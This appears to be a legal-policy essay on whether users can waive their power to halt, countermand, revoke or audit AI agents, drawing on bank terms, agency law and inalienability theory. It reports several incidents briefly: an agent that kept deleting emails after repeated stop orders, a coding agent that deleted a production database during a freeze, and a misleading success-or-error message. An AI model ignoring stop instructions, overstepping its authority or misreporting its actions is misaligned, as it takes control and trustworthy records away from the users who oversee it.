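# Should users be unable to contract away their power to override or halt AI agents?

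## Which powers over an AI agent could a user sign away?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a user, such as buying, booking or sending, without approval of each step. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the hypothetical examples of a person who asks for a two-week trip to Bora Bora and within an hour has it fully booked, with receipts, and a business whose agent sells its product at half its value. The user is the person or business the agent acts for. The provider is the company that supplies and runs the agent and writes the terms of service, which are a contract. People can give up rights by contract, and the question is whether those rights should include a user's powers to stop, correct, dismiss and inspect an agent.

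To waive a right is to agree not to have it or not to use it. A right is non-waivable if its holder legally keeps it even after agreeing to give it up. Consumer and employment law already contain such rights. Philosophers have long discussed the wider class of inalienable rights, which their holders cannot sell, give away or waive, or can give up in only some of these ways.

### The twelve-month promise

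Suppose a user, Joan, has a personal agent with access to her current account, her savings and her logins at a few shops. It pays her bills, buys household goods and moves her savings to accounts with better interest rates. The provider charges $30 a month, or $20 a month if Joan promises not to interrupt the agent for twelve months.

A provider could have respectable reasons for such an offer. An agent that nobody interrupts can commit to a bulk order or a savings account with a notice period, and the provider spends less on sorting out half-finished tasks. The provider could also have worse reasons, such as earning commissions from the shops. Joan and her plan are fictional, and how real terms of service treat interruption is a separate question. The promise is useful as an example because "interrupt" could mean several things.

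### Four control powers

Halting an agent means making it stop acting immediately. Countermanding means overriding a particular instruction or decision while the agent keeps running. Revoking means ending the agent's authority to act for the user, and auditing means seeing a record of what the agent did and on what instructions. Suppose it is a Tuesday in the fourth month, and Joan's agent has paid the electricity bill, is about to order a $900 washing machine, and is set to move $4,000 out of savings on Thursday.

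| What Joan does on Tuesday | Electricity bill | Washing machine | Thursday's transfer | The agent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts the agent | Stays paid | Does not go out | Does not go out | Idle, with its authority intact |
| Countermands the washing machine | Stays paid | Does not go out | Goes ahead | Keeps running |
| Revokes the agent's authority | Stays paid | Does not go out | Does not go out | Needs fresh authority from Joan |
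| Audits the agent | She sees the payment | She sees the pending order | She sees the plan | Keeps running |

None of the four powers can recover the electricity money. Halting can prevent only acts the agent has yet to carry out, and sometimes not all of those. If the agent has already lodged Thursday's transfer with the bank, the bank will make it even if the agent is halted. Perez (2026) makes the general point in *The Law of Stop* that stopping an activity in one place may leave it running in another.

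The method of halting matters too. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that an agent connected to her inbox kept trying to delete emails after she repeatedly told it to stop. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she had to shut the program down on the computer that hosted it. This worked when typing did not because, on Perez's account of how agents run, the model only emits requests and conventional software carries them out. Closing that software or withdrawing its passwords therefore stops the agent whatever the model produces.

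Countermanding an order is less disruptive than halting the agent, since the water bill still gets paid on Wednesday. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise says developers should provide a way to redirect an agent mid-task, separate from ending the whole job. But a countermand has a deadline. Majid (2026), in *HGC*, proposes a design for organisations that change agent suppliers, in which the controlling system uses up a single-use permission immediately before it sends an order. A cancellation that arrives before that moment prevents the order. After it, the order may exist even if no confirmation comes back, so Joan might have to return a washing machine she could have cancelled earlier.

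Majid also distinguishes between giving an agent standing permission to place orders within a limit and approving one particular order. Joan revokes the permission but countermands an order. Halting the agent leaves the permission in place, so the agent can use it as soon as someone restarts it. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) argues that revocation should cancel the agent's credentials and stop its pending actions while leaving the user's own account open.

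Outsiders may be slow to learn that a user has revoked an agent's authority. Agency law governs people who act for others, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) is an influential summary of the American version. Under it, an agent whose authority has ended can still bind the principal (the person the agent acts for) as long as an outsider reasonably believes that the authority continues. If the same rule governed software, a shop that had dealt with Joan's agent for months and hadn't heard about the revocation might hold her to an order the agent placed afterward. Desai and Riedl doubt that applying agency law directly is the best way to manage AI agents, though they use it as a list of the harms to avoid.

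Auditing changes nothing by itself, but Joan cannot countermand an order she does not know about. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a Replit coding agent deleted a founder's production database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes. The founder learned of it only after the deletion was complete. A record can also mislead. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) describes a coding-agent incident in which an error message appeared for a change that had succeeded.

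AI agents vary in how detailed a record they provide. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. Ten provided detailed traces of their actions, and another six showed summaries of the model's reasoning without detailed traces.

Joan's promise "not to interrupt" plainly covers halting. It probably covers countermanding too, and a court could decide either way on whether it covers revoking. She seems to keep her power to audit, which places little burden on the provider and is of limited use to her if she isn't allowed to act on what she learns.

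### Having the power and having permission

Joan may be able to stop the agent and still do wrong by stopping it. The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) distinguished powers from privileges, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* entry explains. A person has a power if she is able to change her own or someone else's rights and duties. She has a privilege, or permission, to do something if she has no duty not to do it. A captain who orders a sailor to scrub the deck uses a power, because the order gives the sailor a new duty.

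In *Stoll v. Stoll* (1936), the California Supreme Court distinguished the power to end an agency from liability for ending it. Edwin Stoll had left his job to manage his elderly father's business for the same salary, under an arrangement that was to last until the final distribution of his father's estate. Just over two years later, a court found the father incompetent, which ended Edwin's authority to act for him. The Supreme Court held that Edwin could still sue for damages. It relied on earlier California decisions about principals who promise not to revoke an agent's authority for a fixed time. Such a principal, in the words of one decision, "still retains the power to terminate the agency", and the agent cannot prevent it, but the principal must pay damages for breaking the promise.

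When Joan presses stop in the fourth month, her legal position depends on what the promise did. If it had no legal effect, she has both the power and the permission to stop the agent, so it stops and she owes nothing. If it removed only the permission, the agent stops but she owes the provider compensation, perhaps the $40 in discounts she has received so far, perhaps more. If it removed the power as well, she is still bound by whatever the agent buys next week.

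All this assumes that the user has a technical means of stopping the agent. Perez distinguishes the technical means of interrupting a system from the authority to interrupt it, and tested the distinction on some 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which two language models coded independently. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational and economic harms, and mostly technical for agentic systems. The proportions are rough because the database collects publicly reported cases, but they suggest that a user in Joan's position could win the legal argument and still have no working control.

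### Leaving a right unused, waiving it, handing it over

Joan could leave the agent alone for twelve months without giving up any power over it, because she would still be free to change her mind on any evening. If she signed a waiver, she would give up that freedom in advance.

A transfer goes further than a waiver, because someone else acquires the right. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a computer's owner can waive her claim against a friend by letting him use the computer, or transfer the claim by giving him the computer. A clause that let only the provider decide when the agent stops would transfer a control power. A waiver would only require Joan to leave the agent alone for a year, whereas a transfer would also let the provider halt the agent at will.

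Ordinary delegation is neither of these. When Joan lets the agent pay a bill, she keeps the account and the right to pay from it, and "only the mode of exercise changes", as *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) puts it. Zhang and Xu include the same idea in their definition of delegation and require that it be revocable. Without effective revocation, they argue, delegation begins to resemble a transfer of the account. The twelve-month promise falls between delegation and transfer. Joan signs it as a delegation, but for as long as she cannot end it, she has something closer to an account that the provider's software operates in her name.

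### How a contract can remove or weaken a power

The provider has several ways to get what it wants from Joan, and only some of them look like a waiver.

The simplest arrangement is an outright waiver, in which Joan agrees not to halt or override the agent, or revoke its authority, for twelve months. An irrevocable authorisation is meant to remove the power itself: Joan grants the agent authority for a year and agrees that any attempt to withdraw it will have no effect. An exit fee leaves her free to stop the agent at any time for, say, $150. A $5 fee is only a nuisance, but for most households a fee of $5,000 has the same effect as a waiver.

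The provider can also withdraw service from a user who uses the power. If halting the agent closes Joan's account and deletes her payment history and saved logins, she will hesitate to halt it over one doubtful washing machine purchase. Or the contract can require her to prove that the agent has made an error before she may interrupt it. The evidence for that is mostly in the provider's records, so her power to halt the agent depends on her power to audit those records.

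Finally, the provider can sell a product with no stop function and leave the contract silent. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied. Four others acted autonomously and had no documented stop option, and on some business platforms the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. These findings concern documentation, so an undocumented stop button may exist. Still, Wang and colleagues concluded from 695 incidents that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends on how an agent is set up for use, not only on the model. Whoever makes those setup choices can therefore determine much of the control Joan has before she reads any terms.

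A law that only voided waiver clauses would not remove an exit fee or require a stop button. The button would need a separate rule, like the one the EU AI Act imposes on high-risk systems. That category may well not include a household agent, and Perez points out that the Act leaves open who may order the stop.

### Default and mandatory rules

Whether any of these clauses works depends on whether it conflicts with a default rule or a mandatory one. A default rule applies unless the parties agree otherwise, while a mandatory rule applies whatever they agree. One section of the American Law Institute's Restatement contains both. Under its mandatory rule, an agent's authority ends when the principal revokes it, "notwithstanding any agreement between principal and agent". Its default rule covers a power given as security, for instance if Joan borrowed the price of the washing machine from the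 provider and let it draw the repayments from her account. She could not revoke that power "unless otherwise agreed", so the default favours the lender.

Some defaults are harder to change than others. DeMott, who was the Restatement's Reporter, discusses the "sticky" default that an agent must be loyal to the principal in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015). A principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise breach this duty, but a general clause is not enough. The agent must disclose the material facts and deal fairly, and the consent must concern a specific act or a type of act that the principal could expect. Legal theorists call the conditions for changing a default "altering rules". An altering rule for Joan's plan might require a separate screen for the promise, or a week in which she could withdraw it.

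In Hohfeld's terms, waiving a right is the use of a power. A law that makes Joan's right to halt an AI agent non-waivable therefore protects her power to stop the agent by taking away her power to bind herself. People who disagree about such laws often disagree about which power is worth more to her.

The law could enforce Joan's promise like any other, on the grounds that she is an adult, she took $10 a month for it, and the rule that lets users halt their agents is a default she bargained away. It could instead make that rule mandatory, so that Joan can stop the agent in the fourth month whatever she signed. A third option is to enforce the promise only under certain conditions, which might concern how she agreed to it, how long it lasts, which accounts the agent can reach or how much she must pay to leave. A legislature could also treat these powers differently, letting Joan sell her right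 to override a grocery order but not her right to halt a transfer of her savings or to see the record of it afterwards.

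## What do current terms of service do to these powers?

The rules that large American banks introduced for AI agents in 2026 differ from Joan's promise not to interrupt. Citi (2026) added a section on agents to its online banking agreement in November, and JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* include a similar notice. Both banks hold customers responsible for their agents' mistakes, but neither has a clause in which the customer gives up the power to stop an agent. A third large bank also requires customers to keep proof that they dismissed an agent.

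Joan has contracts with both her agent's provider and her bank that affect what the agent does with her money. The bank is a counterparty, which receives the agent's instructions but has no say in how the agent works. A provider might want her to promise not to interrupt the agent, but a bank gains nothing from that promise and would often prefer her to switch the agent off. The absence of such waivers from bank terms is therefore weak evidence about what providers will ask for.

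### The providers' terms

The best survey of providers' terms is by Loyal Agents (2026), a project that wants companies to accept duties of loyalty to the people their agents serve. It compared the consumer terms of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as they stood on 19 April 2026, and published dated copies so others could check the quotations. It asked whether each company expressly denied being the user's agent or owing her loyalty, shifted risk to her without such a denial, did neither, or accepted defined duties such as care and obedience. All four companies shifted risk to the user without such a denial, and paying for a subscription made no material difference.

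The express denials of agency appear in business contracts. OpenAI's agreement with business customers states that the parties "are not legal partners or agents but are independent contractors", and xAI's enterprise terms have a similar clause. These clauses could affect customers' control without mentioning it, because a customer relying on the agency-law rule that a principal can always revoke an agent's authority must first show that an agency exists.

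Consumers face low limits on what they can recover. Google caps its liability at $200 or twelve months of fees, whichever is greater, and xAI at $100 or the fees paid. If Joan's provider used Google's formula and her agent wrongly transferred $4,000, she could recover at most $240, her subscription fees for a year. xAI also forbids consumers to use Grok for "high-stakes automated decisions" that affect matters such as legal rights, so a user who lets it manage her savings might be in breach even if nothing goes wrong.

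Loyal Agents reports no waiver of the power to stop an agent, but it sorted the terms by the duties that companies accept or refuse, and did not record whether users can halt an agent, revoke its authority or see its logs. It studied the general terms of four chatbots, and notes that a company building an agent on one of these models can add its own customer agreement, with better or worse terms. The four did not include personal agents such as Meta's Muse, whose growing popularity is linked to the banks' new rules in *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* (Barmann, 2026).

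Some suppliers of business software go further. PromptArmor, which sells alerts about changes to vendors' terms, quotes Docker's terms in *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'*. Docker, which makes tools for programmers, disclaims liability for what an AI agent does "regardless of whether such actions were authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable", and its customers must defend it if a third party sues. Splunk, another software company, makes customers primarily responsible for reviewing and approving what its agents do. On PromptArmor's reading, a customer who fails to keep a human in the loop may also have to cover claims against Splunk. This is nearly the reverse of Joan's plan, because Splunk's customers have a duty to use the powers she would give up.

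### Wells Fargo's Section 15

Wells Fargo changed its online banking agreement on 24 November 2026. The bank told customers in a summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), that they didn't need to do anything and that continuing to use the service would bind them to the new version. Under the new version, requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you", customers have responsibilities for managing the tool's access, and the bank can block certain tools.

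The agreement is firmer than the summary. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the new Section 15, which covers about 70 million digital banking customers. Under that section, an agent's instructions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you", whereas "may be treated" would have left the bank some room to consider a customer's objection. The customer alone is responsible for monitoring the agent and keeping it within its authority, and bears the risk even if someone tricks the agent with hidden instructions (prompt injection). The definition of an agent also includes software that acts "non-autonomously", so Faisal thinks it could cover a scheduled bookkeeping script.

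Section 15 also makes the customer responsible for "properly and timely revoking any authorization". She must keep evidence that she did so and produce it if the bank asks. Until she notifies the bank, she is responsible for whatever the agent does, even if she believes she has already revoked its authorization.

Suppose Joan banks with Wells Fargo and revokes her agent's authority on Tuesday, using the provider's app. The provider fails to delete her bank login, and on Thursday the agent moves the $4,000 anyway. The agent had no authority as between Joan and the provider, but the transfer still counts as hers in her dealings with the bank, because nobody told the bank she had revoked the agent's authority. She needed to notify both the provider and the bank, and to keep a record of doing so. A confirmation email from the provider would help her show when she dismissed the agent, but not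 that she told the bank. If the agent was using her own password, changing it would probably have been the surest step, because that locks the agent out of her account and should leave a record at the bank.

Much of this is older than AI agents. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already had rules for delegates, the people a customer appoints to use her account. Their transactions count as authorised, "including those you did not want or intend", until the customer tells the bank that their authority has ended and the bank has had a reasonable opportunity to act. But each delegate has a separate username and password, and the customer may be able to limit a delegate to viewing the account. To revoke a delegate's authority under the May version, the customer also only had to give notice; the duty to keep evidence of revocation was added for software.

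Federal law already puts much of the loss on the customer too. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) calls it "largely settled" that a customer who gives her login to another person or a piece of software must bear the consequences, unless the bank had received notice that she had revoked the access or the bank broke its own security procedures. For consumer accounts, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E presume that a transfer is authorised if the consumer gave an agent her credentials to make payments, even if the agent goes beyond what she intended.

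For that reason, Section 15 changes less for a household than the headlines suggest. Its liability rules are also "subject to applicable law or regulation", so a statute that protects the consumer overrides them. The wording is riskier for a small business. Regulation E's $50 cap on a customer's liability for unauthorised transfers generally doesn't cover business accounts, as Faisal notes, so the contract decides more of the outcome.

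### Blocked in October, liable in November

Several banks had begun restricting agents a month earlier. According to Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026), Citi said it did not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or make transactions, though customers could still give certain data-sharing services read-only access. JPMorgan Chase said it would block agents as well. Bank of America was limiting their access while it worked out who is liable for payments that an agent authorises, and said a human should approve money leaving an account. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) counted four of the biggest American banks adopting such restrictions within a week. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Wells Fargo was also trying to contain the risks.

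Citi's contract is looser than that policy. In the November section, Citi only cautions customers against using outside agents. If a customer uses one anyway, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised, as well as anything done by someone who obtains the customer's login because the agent leaked it. The bank does not have to investigate, even if the agent's actions contradict the customer's prompts. A customer whose agent gets past the block therefore bears the loss, unless the law provides otherwise.

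JPMorgan Chase allows agents into its systems only if they identify themselves, label their traffic and answer truthfully when asked whether they are human. PromptArmor objects that nobody can guarantee a truthful answer from a language model, because its answers vary. The bank holds the customer responsible if the agent misreads an instruction or "exceeds the authority you gave it".

| | Customer's power to stop the agent | Who bears the loss | Records and proof | What the bank may do |
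|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo's Section 15, as quoted by Faisal | Customer must revoke in good time | Customer, at least until she notifies the bank | Customer keeps evidence of revocation | Restrict agents' access or require customers to register them |
| Citi | No waiver, and no express right either | Customer, even if the login leaks | Bank's records are conclusive without "substantial evidence to the contrary" | Cut off any outside agent without notice |
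| JPMorgan Chase | No waiver, and no express right either | Customer, even if the agent exceeds its authority | Agent must label its traffic | Limit or end an agent's access at its "sole discretion" |

Citi accepts no liability for failing to stop an automatic recurring transfer if the customer's stop instruction arrives less than three business days before the transfer. If Thursday's $4,000 transfer were automatic and recurring, Joan's instruction on Tuesday would come too late for her to hold the bank responsible.

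### A waiver compared with a shift of losses and proof

None of these clauses removes a control power. Joan can still halt her agent, countermand an order or revoke the agent's authority without breaking any promise to the bank. The clauses determine what she loses if she acts too late, or acts in time but can't prove it. A law that voided waivers of control powers would leave all of these clauses in force.

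Wells Fargo writes express waivers when it wants them. Under the May agreement, customers waive jury trials and class actions and take most disputes to arbitration. The bank warns them that arbitration may allow less "discovery", the process by which each side obtains the other's records. Less discovery would matter to a customer in a dispute over revocation, because the bank or the provider is likely to hold some of the evidence she needs. The bank's summary of the November changes lists no change to these terms.

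Panellists at a banking conference in November discussed how a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The agent's provider is better placed to know what Joan asked for, so she would have to combine the bank's record with the provider's to show that the agent had made a mistake. That will be hard with the many agents that provide no detailed trace of their actions.

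The banks have a reasonable argument for this. A bank that receives the correct password and a valid instruction cannot tell whether the agent misunderstood its user. Joan chose the agent, decided which accounts it could reach and can switch it off, so she is better placed than the bank to prevent the loss. The argument is weaker when a provider makes it, because the provider designed the agent and its stop button. If a faulty stop button costs Joan $4,000 and the provider at most $240, the provider has little financial reason to fix it beyond protecting its reputation. A New York enforcement attorney told the same conference that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. It is uncertain how far courts will accept either argument, because courts and legislators have yet to settle who is responsible when an agent harms its user or someone else (Kim, 2026).

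The banks' argument also depends on Joan being free to stop the agent. If she had signed the twelve-month promise, Wells Fargo would hold her responsible for revoking the agent's authority in good time, while the provider would hold her to her promise not to interrupt it. She could avoid further losses at the bank only by breaking her agreement with the provider. If she kept that agreement, the provider's liability cap would leave her with most of any resulting loss.

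### The powers that banks keep

The banks are much more explicit about their own power to stop an agent than about the customer's. Citi can suspend one "at any time without notice". This can protect Joan, who might be asleep when her agent starts emptying her savings. But if the bank cuts the agent off the night before her water bill is due, the bill goes unpaid, and she may learn of it from the water company. Her agent would also keep running at the shops, where the bank has no control over it.

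Banks also have commercial reasons to use this power. According to Albu, American lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more interest. Moving savings to better rates is one of the jobs Joan gave her agent. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, notes that the largest banks have tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. Citi's new section doesn't apply to tools that Citi provides.

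The banks can also change the terms. Wells Fargo promises advance notice of changes that may hurt the customer, and Citi gives whatever notice the law requires, but at both banks a customer accepts the new version by continuing to use the service. Since Citi treats an agent's access as authorised by the customer, an agent that logs in to pay her electricity bill might also accept new terms on her behalf.

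## What reasons have been given for making a right inalienable?

None of the banks asks Joan to give up a control power, so a legislature that banned her twelve-month promise would be banning a bargain that may hardly exist yet. The legislature would need a good reason, since Joan is an adult and wants the discount. The modern debate about such reasons goes back to *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972).

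### Who starts with the power

Calabresi and Melamed describe two decisions a legal system must make when people's interests conflict. The first is whose interest to favour, and they call the favoured position an entitlement. In their recurring example, Taney likes noise and his neighbour Marshall likes silence. Either Taney is entitled to make noise or Marshall is entitled to quiet, and if the state refuses to choose, the stronger man wins. The second decision is how to protect the entitlement, including whether its holder may sell it.

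Joan wants to be able to stop her agent, while the provider wants a year without interruptions. If lawmakers don't know which side can avoid the costs more cheaply, Calabresi and Melamed would give the entitlement to the side that the other can more easily buy it from, so that a trade can correct a wrong guess. That favours Joan, because a provider can offer a discount to a million users on one sign-up screen, but a million users could hardly each negotiate for a stop button.

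But this reasoning also supports enforcing a user's promise to give up her control powers. If users start with those powers because providers can cheaply buy them, banning the sale removes the means of correcting a mistake about who should hold them. Anyone who wants the ban has to explain what is wrong with the sale itself.

### Three ways to protect an entitlement

A property rule protects Joan's car, which means anyone who wants it must pay a price she accepts. If a careless driver dents it, a liability rule requires the driver to pay her damages set by a court, even if Joan would never have agreed to the dent for that amount. Her vote is inalienable, which means she can't sell it to anyone.

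Most entitlements are protected by different rules in different situations. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, a property rule protects Taney's house when Marshall wants to buy it, a liability rule applies when the government takes it and pays compensation, and the house is inalienable while Taney is drunk. Lawmakers could likewise apply any of these three rules to a user's power to halt an AI agent.

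Under a property rule, a user can sell her power to override or halt an AI agent for $10 a month. Once she has sold it, she must buy it back at whatever price the provider will accept. If the agent is buying a $900 washing machine and the provider wants $800 to stop the purchase, she must either pay the $800 or accept the machine.

Under a liability rule, she can stop the agent despite her promise if she pays a sum set by a court. The older Californian cases on promises not to revoke an agent's authority had roughly this result. Calabresi and Melamed noticed that writers on pollution had overlooked the equivalent rule, under which a neighbour can shut down a polluter but must compensate him. Kennedy and Fisher describe an Arizona case from about the same time, *Spur Industries v. Del E. Webb Development Company*, in which the smell and flies from a cattle feedlot annoyed the residents of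 a growing retirement community. The court closed the feedlot but made the community's developer pay a reasonable part of the cost of moving or closing it.

Kennedy and Fisher credit the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky with the objection that a liability rule is only as good as the court's estimate of the harm. Suppose an interruption costs the provider $60. If the court makes Joan pay $10, she will stop the agent over minor problems. If it makes her pay $600, she will let the agent make a $400 mistake. If the contract sets an exit fee instead, the provider chooses the amount and has an interest in making it high.

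If the power is inalienable, Joan can halt the agent in the fourth month and owes nothing for doing so.

### Restrictions short of a ban

Calabresi and Melamed's third category also includes rules that only set conditions for a valid sale, so a law requiring a separate screen for Joan's promise would belong there. In *Inalienability and the Theory of Property Rights*, Susan Rose-Ackerman (1985) divided this category by asking who may hold the entitlement, what the holder may or must do with it, and whether the holder may sell it, give it away or do neither. The law can treat sales and gifts differently. A woman can give her brother a kidney but can't sell him one. An insolvent debtor may often sell her car at a fair price but can't give it to her brother to keep it from her creditors.

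These distinctions matter for the power to override or halt an AI agent. If Joan goes into hospital, she may want her sister to be able to halt her agent. A law against every kind of transfer would leave nobody able to stop it while Joan is under anaesthetic. A law could instead bar only the provider from holding the power, since the provider would otherwise both run the agent and decide when it stops.

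A ban on sales alone works fairly well for kidneys, but it would work badly for the right to override or halt an AI agent. The provider couldn't pay a user $10 a month to waive the right, but it could put the same waiver in its standard terms and pay nothing. A law aimed at such terms has to cover free waivers as well as paid ones.

Rose-Ackerman also thought inalienability was often a second-best remedy, to be used when a more precise one costs too much or fails. If the trouble with Joan's promise is that users don't understand it, a clear explanation would be more precise than a ban. So would making providers pay for faults in their agents, if those faults are the trouble. The case for a ban therefore weakens as these other remedies improve, and lawmakers would have to revisit the ban.

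*Limited Inalienability Rules* (2019) describes a narrower restriction that closely fits the revocation of an agent's authority. The holder of a right may transfer it but must keep the power to revoke the transfer without penalty. Joan could hand her accounts to the agent for twelve months and still dismiss it in the fourth. The rule would also cover exit fees, because revocation must be free of penalty. Joan and the provider would disagree about whether repaying the $40 in discounts she had already received was a refund or a penalty. Halting, countermanding and auditing would need separate rules.

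### Harm to people outside the contract

Economists are most comfortable with banning a sale when it harms someone outside it. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, Taney sells his land to a polluter and the neighbours' land loses value. The neighbours could pool their money to pay Taney not to sell, but there are many of them and each would rather let the others pay. The state could instead tax such sales by the amount of the harm. If that tax would be too high for any polluter to pay, a ban is cheaper than setting up the tax.

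Suppose Joan's agent also sells her old furniture, and a fault makes it send dozens of messages to each of 5,000 strangers. If each stranger would pay 50 cents to make it stop, stopping it is worth $2,500 to them, while Joan receives $120 a year for promising not to stop it. None of them will track her down and offer to pay her. Nor will anyone sue over 50 cents, so a rule requiring Joan or the provider to compensate them would have little effect. Her promise could then do more harm than good overall, even though both parties to it are content.

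This reason applies even if Joan is neither careless nor confused, because other people bear the loss. It applies most directly to halting. It also applies to revoking if someone has stolen the agent's credentials, and to auditing if the record is the only way to trace whom the agent contacted. Countermanding matters less, though it would be enough for a single bad message.

The strangers need somebody to stop the agent, but it needn't be Joan. If she waived her power, the provider could still halt it. Harm to strangers therefore supports a non-waivable right for the user only if she would notice the trouble sooner than the provider, or be more willing to act on it. Even a user who keeps the power may ignore the complaints and leave the agent running. If harm to strangers were the only concern, a duty to stop a malfunctioning agent would protect them better than a right to do so.

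Richard Epstein's *Why Restrain Alienation?* (1985) argues that because people who trade freely normally both expect to gain, a restraint on sale is justified only if the sale would harm someone outside the bargain. Such a restraint makes most sense when the law cannot easily address that harm directly. Epstein also supports restraints that protect common resources. Landowners along a stream can each draw water for their own land without exhausting it, but if each could sell water to distant buyers, the stream might run dry. Restricting sales limits the total amount drawn.

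Something similar could happen with agents that share a payment system. If the system falters and hundreds of thousands of agents keep retrying, together they could keep it from recovering, even though each user adds almost nothing to the load. This would be worse if a million users had waived the power to halt their agents. But the system's owner can also block the agents itself, as several American banks showed in October, so the common-resource argument is better suited to systems that nobody can close.

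On Epstein's approach, most of Joan's promise would stand. The $4,000 is her own money, and she bears the loss if the agent moves it to a poor account. She could still escape the promise if the provider had lied to or threatened her, since those are ordinary defences to any contract. This is the simplest argument for enforcing waivers, and it assumes her signature is good evidence that she expected to gain and knew enough to judge.

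### Offence and personhood

Calabresi and Melamed also counted offence as an outside cost. If Taney sells himself into slavery or sells a kidney, Marshall may be unhappy just because he knows of it. They called such costs "moralisms". No court can put an acceptable price on Marshall's unhappiness, so the state must either ignore it or forbid the sale. Calabresi and Melamed accepted that such unhappiness would often be too slight to justify a ban.

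Few people would be troubled that a neighbour can't cancel a washing machine. More might be troubled if an agent answered messages from Joan's mother for a year and Joan had no right to dismiss it. This ground therefore applies above all to the right to revoke an agent's authority, and it would remain even if Joan had made an informed choice. But it is hard to limit. Someone who dislikes the idea of software writing to Joan's mother may dislike it just as much when Joan can switch it off, so the same offence would support banning the service altogether. The slavery example also recalls an older argument, that nobody can hand over her own will, which doesn't depend on anyone being upset.

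Margaret Jane Radin argued in *Market-Inalienability* (1987) that some things are so bound up with who a person is that treating them as goods with a price damages people's understanding of themselves and of one another. A wedding ring, for example, means something to its wearer that it doesn't mean to a jeweller. Radin thought people should be able to give some of these things away but not sell them, a status she called market-inalienability. For others, she preferred to allow a market but regulate it to protect what is personal, as housing and employment law do.

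On Radin's view, Joan's four powers matter less than the tasks her agent performs. Money is almost completely interchangeable, so her power to countermand a savings transfer has a weak claim to protection, even though losing the savings could hurt her badly. Her power to revoke the authority of an agent that writes to her friends, or chooses which of their messages she sees, has a much stronger claim. A legislature that followed Radin might let her sell control over grocery orders but not over her correspondence with friends.

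Radin herself recognised the main objection, which she called a double bind. People often sell personal things because they need the money, and a ban takes away the money without removing the need. If Joan is short of $120, forbidding her promise makes her poorer. *Invaluable Goods*, a review of Radin's later book *Contested Commodities*, argues that having the law decide which goods are deeply personal is not clearly better than letting people decide for themselves in a market. It also argues that there is no clear evidence of how talk of prices affects behaviour. Both doubts apply to agents. For example, one user might consider her correspondence the most private thing she has, while another would gladly leave all her email to an agent.

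In her later book *Boilerplate*, Radin (2013) gives a different reason, which applies mainly to the power to audit. Standard-form contracts often take away the means of enforcing rights, such as the right to sue. She argues that such easy waivers leave people in something close to anarchy, at the mercy of the firm that wrote the form, and divide the public into those who still have legal rights and those who don't. She would therefore keep these rights out of the market to some degree.

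A user often needs the record to prove a mistake, so giving it up could deprive her of much of her remedy. This argument has some force even if she read and understood the clause, because the harm Radin describes falls on the legal system as well as on her, and clearer consent would not cure it. But Joan could give up daily access to the record and still obtain it in a lawsuit, if the provider had kept it and her contract didn't require arbitration. For proving a mistake, a duty on the provider to preserve the record might help her more than a right to look at it every evening.

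### Binding oneself against temptation

One reason for making a right inalienable is that people may want to limit their own later choices. Calabresi and Melamed call this "self paternalism"; it is also known as precommitment. Their examples are Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and citizens who pass a bill of rights so that they can't yield to a passing mood. They deny that this is really paternalism, because the people who give up the freedom chose to do so. A law against waivers could work this way for users who know that they click through sign-up screens late at night and would like the law to prevent them from signing away anything important there.

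But Joan might be making her promise to bind herself, as Ulysses did. She may have raided her savings three times in two years and want an agent that will keep moving money into the savings account even if she tells it to stop on a Friday evening. A power to override the agent that she couldn't waive would defeat her plan. Lawmakers who rely on the Ulysses argument have to decide whether the temptation is taking the discount or interrupting the agent, and the answer will differ between users.

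How much reason a user has to give up a power also depends on the power. People do override sensible plans on impulse, so a prudent user has most reason to restrict countermanding. Users have less reason to give up halting, which can also be impulsive but is the obvious response to an emergency, and Ulysses expected to be untied once the ship had passed the island. They have little reason to give up reading logs, since few are likely to need protection from that temptation. The case for giving up revoking depends largely on how long the promise lasts. A month without that power could get Joan past a bad week, but a year would bind her long after the temptation had passed.

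A legislature can't precommit on behalf of people who didn't ask it to. A ban would bind both users who wanted protection from waivers on sign-up screens and users who wanted to promise not to override or halt an agent. For the second group, the ban is paternalistic. If self-binding were the only reason for a ban, the law could instead let users register in advance to have their waivers treated as void, and leave everyone else free to waive the right.

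### Protecting people from their own choices

True paternalism, in Calabresi and Melamed's sense, applies when other people know better than Taney what will make him better off. They treated it as a matter of efficiency. Kennedy and Fisher consider this unusual because economists ordinarily judge what benefits people by their own choices, and Calabresi and Melamed admitted that true paternalism departs from this test. If Taney can choose wrongly, the bargain he would strike does not prove what is best for him.

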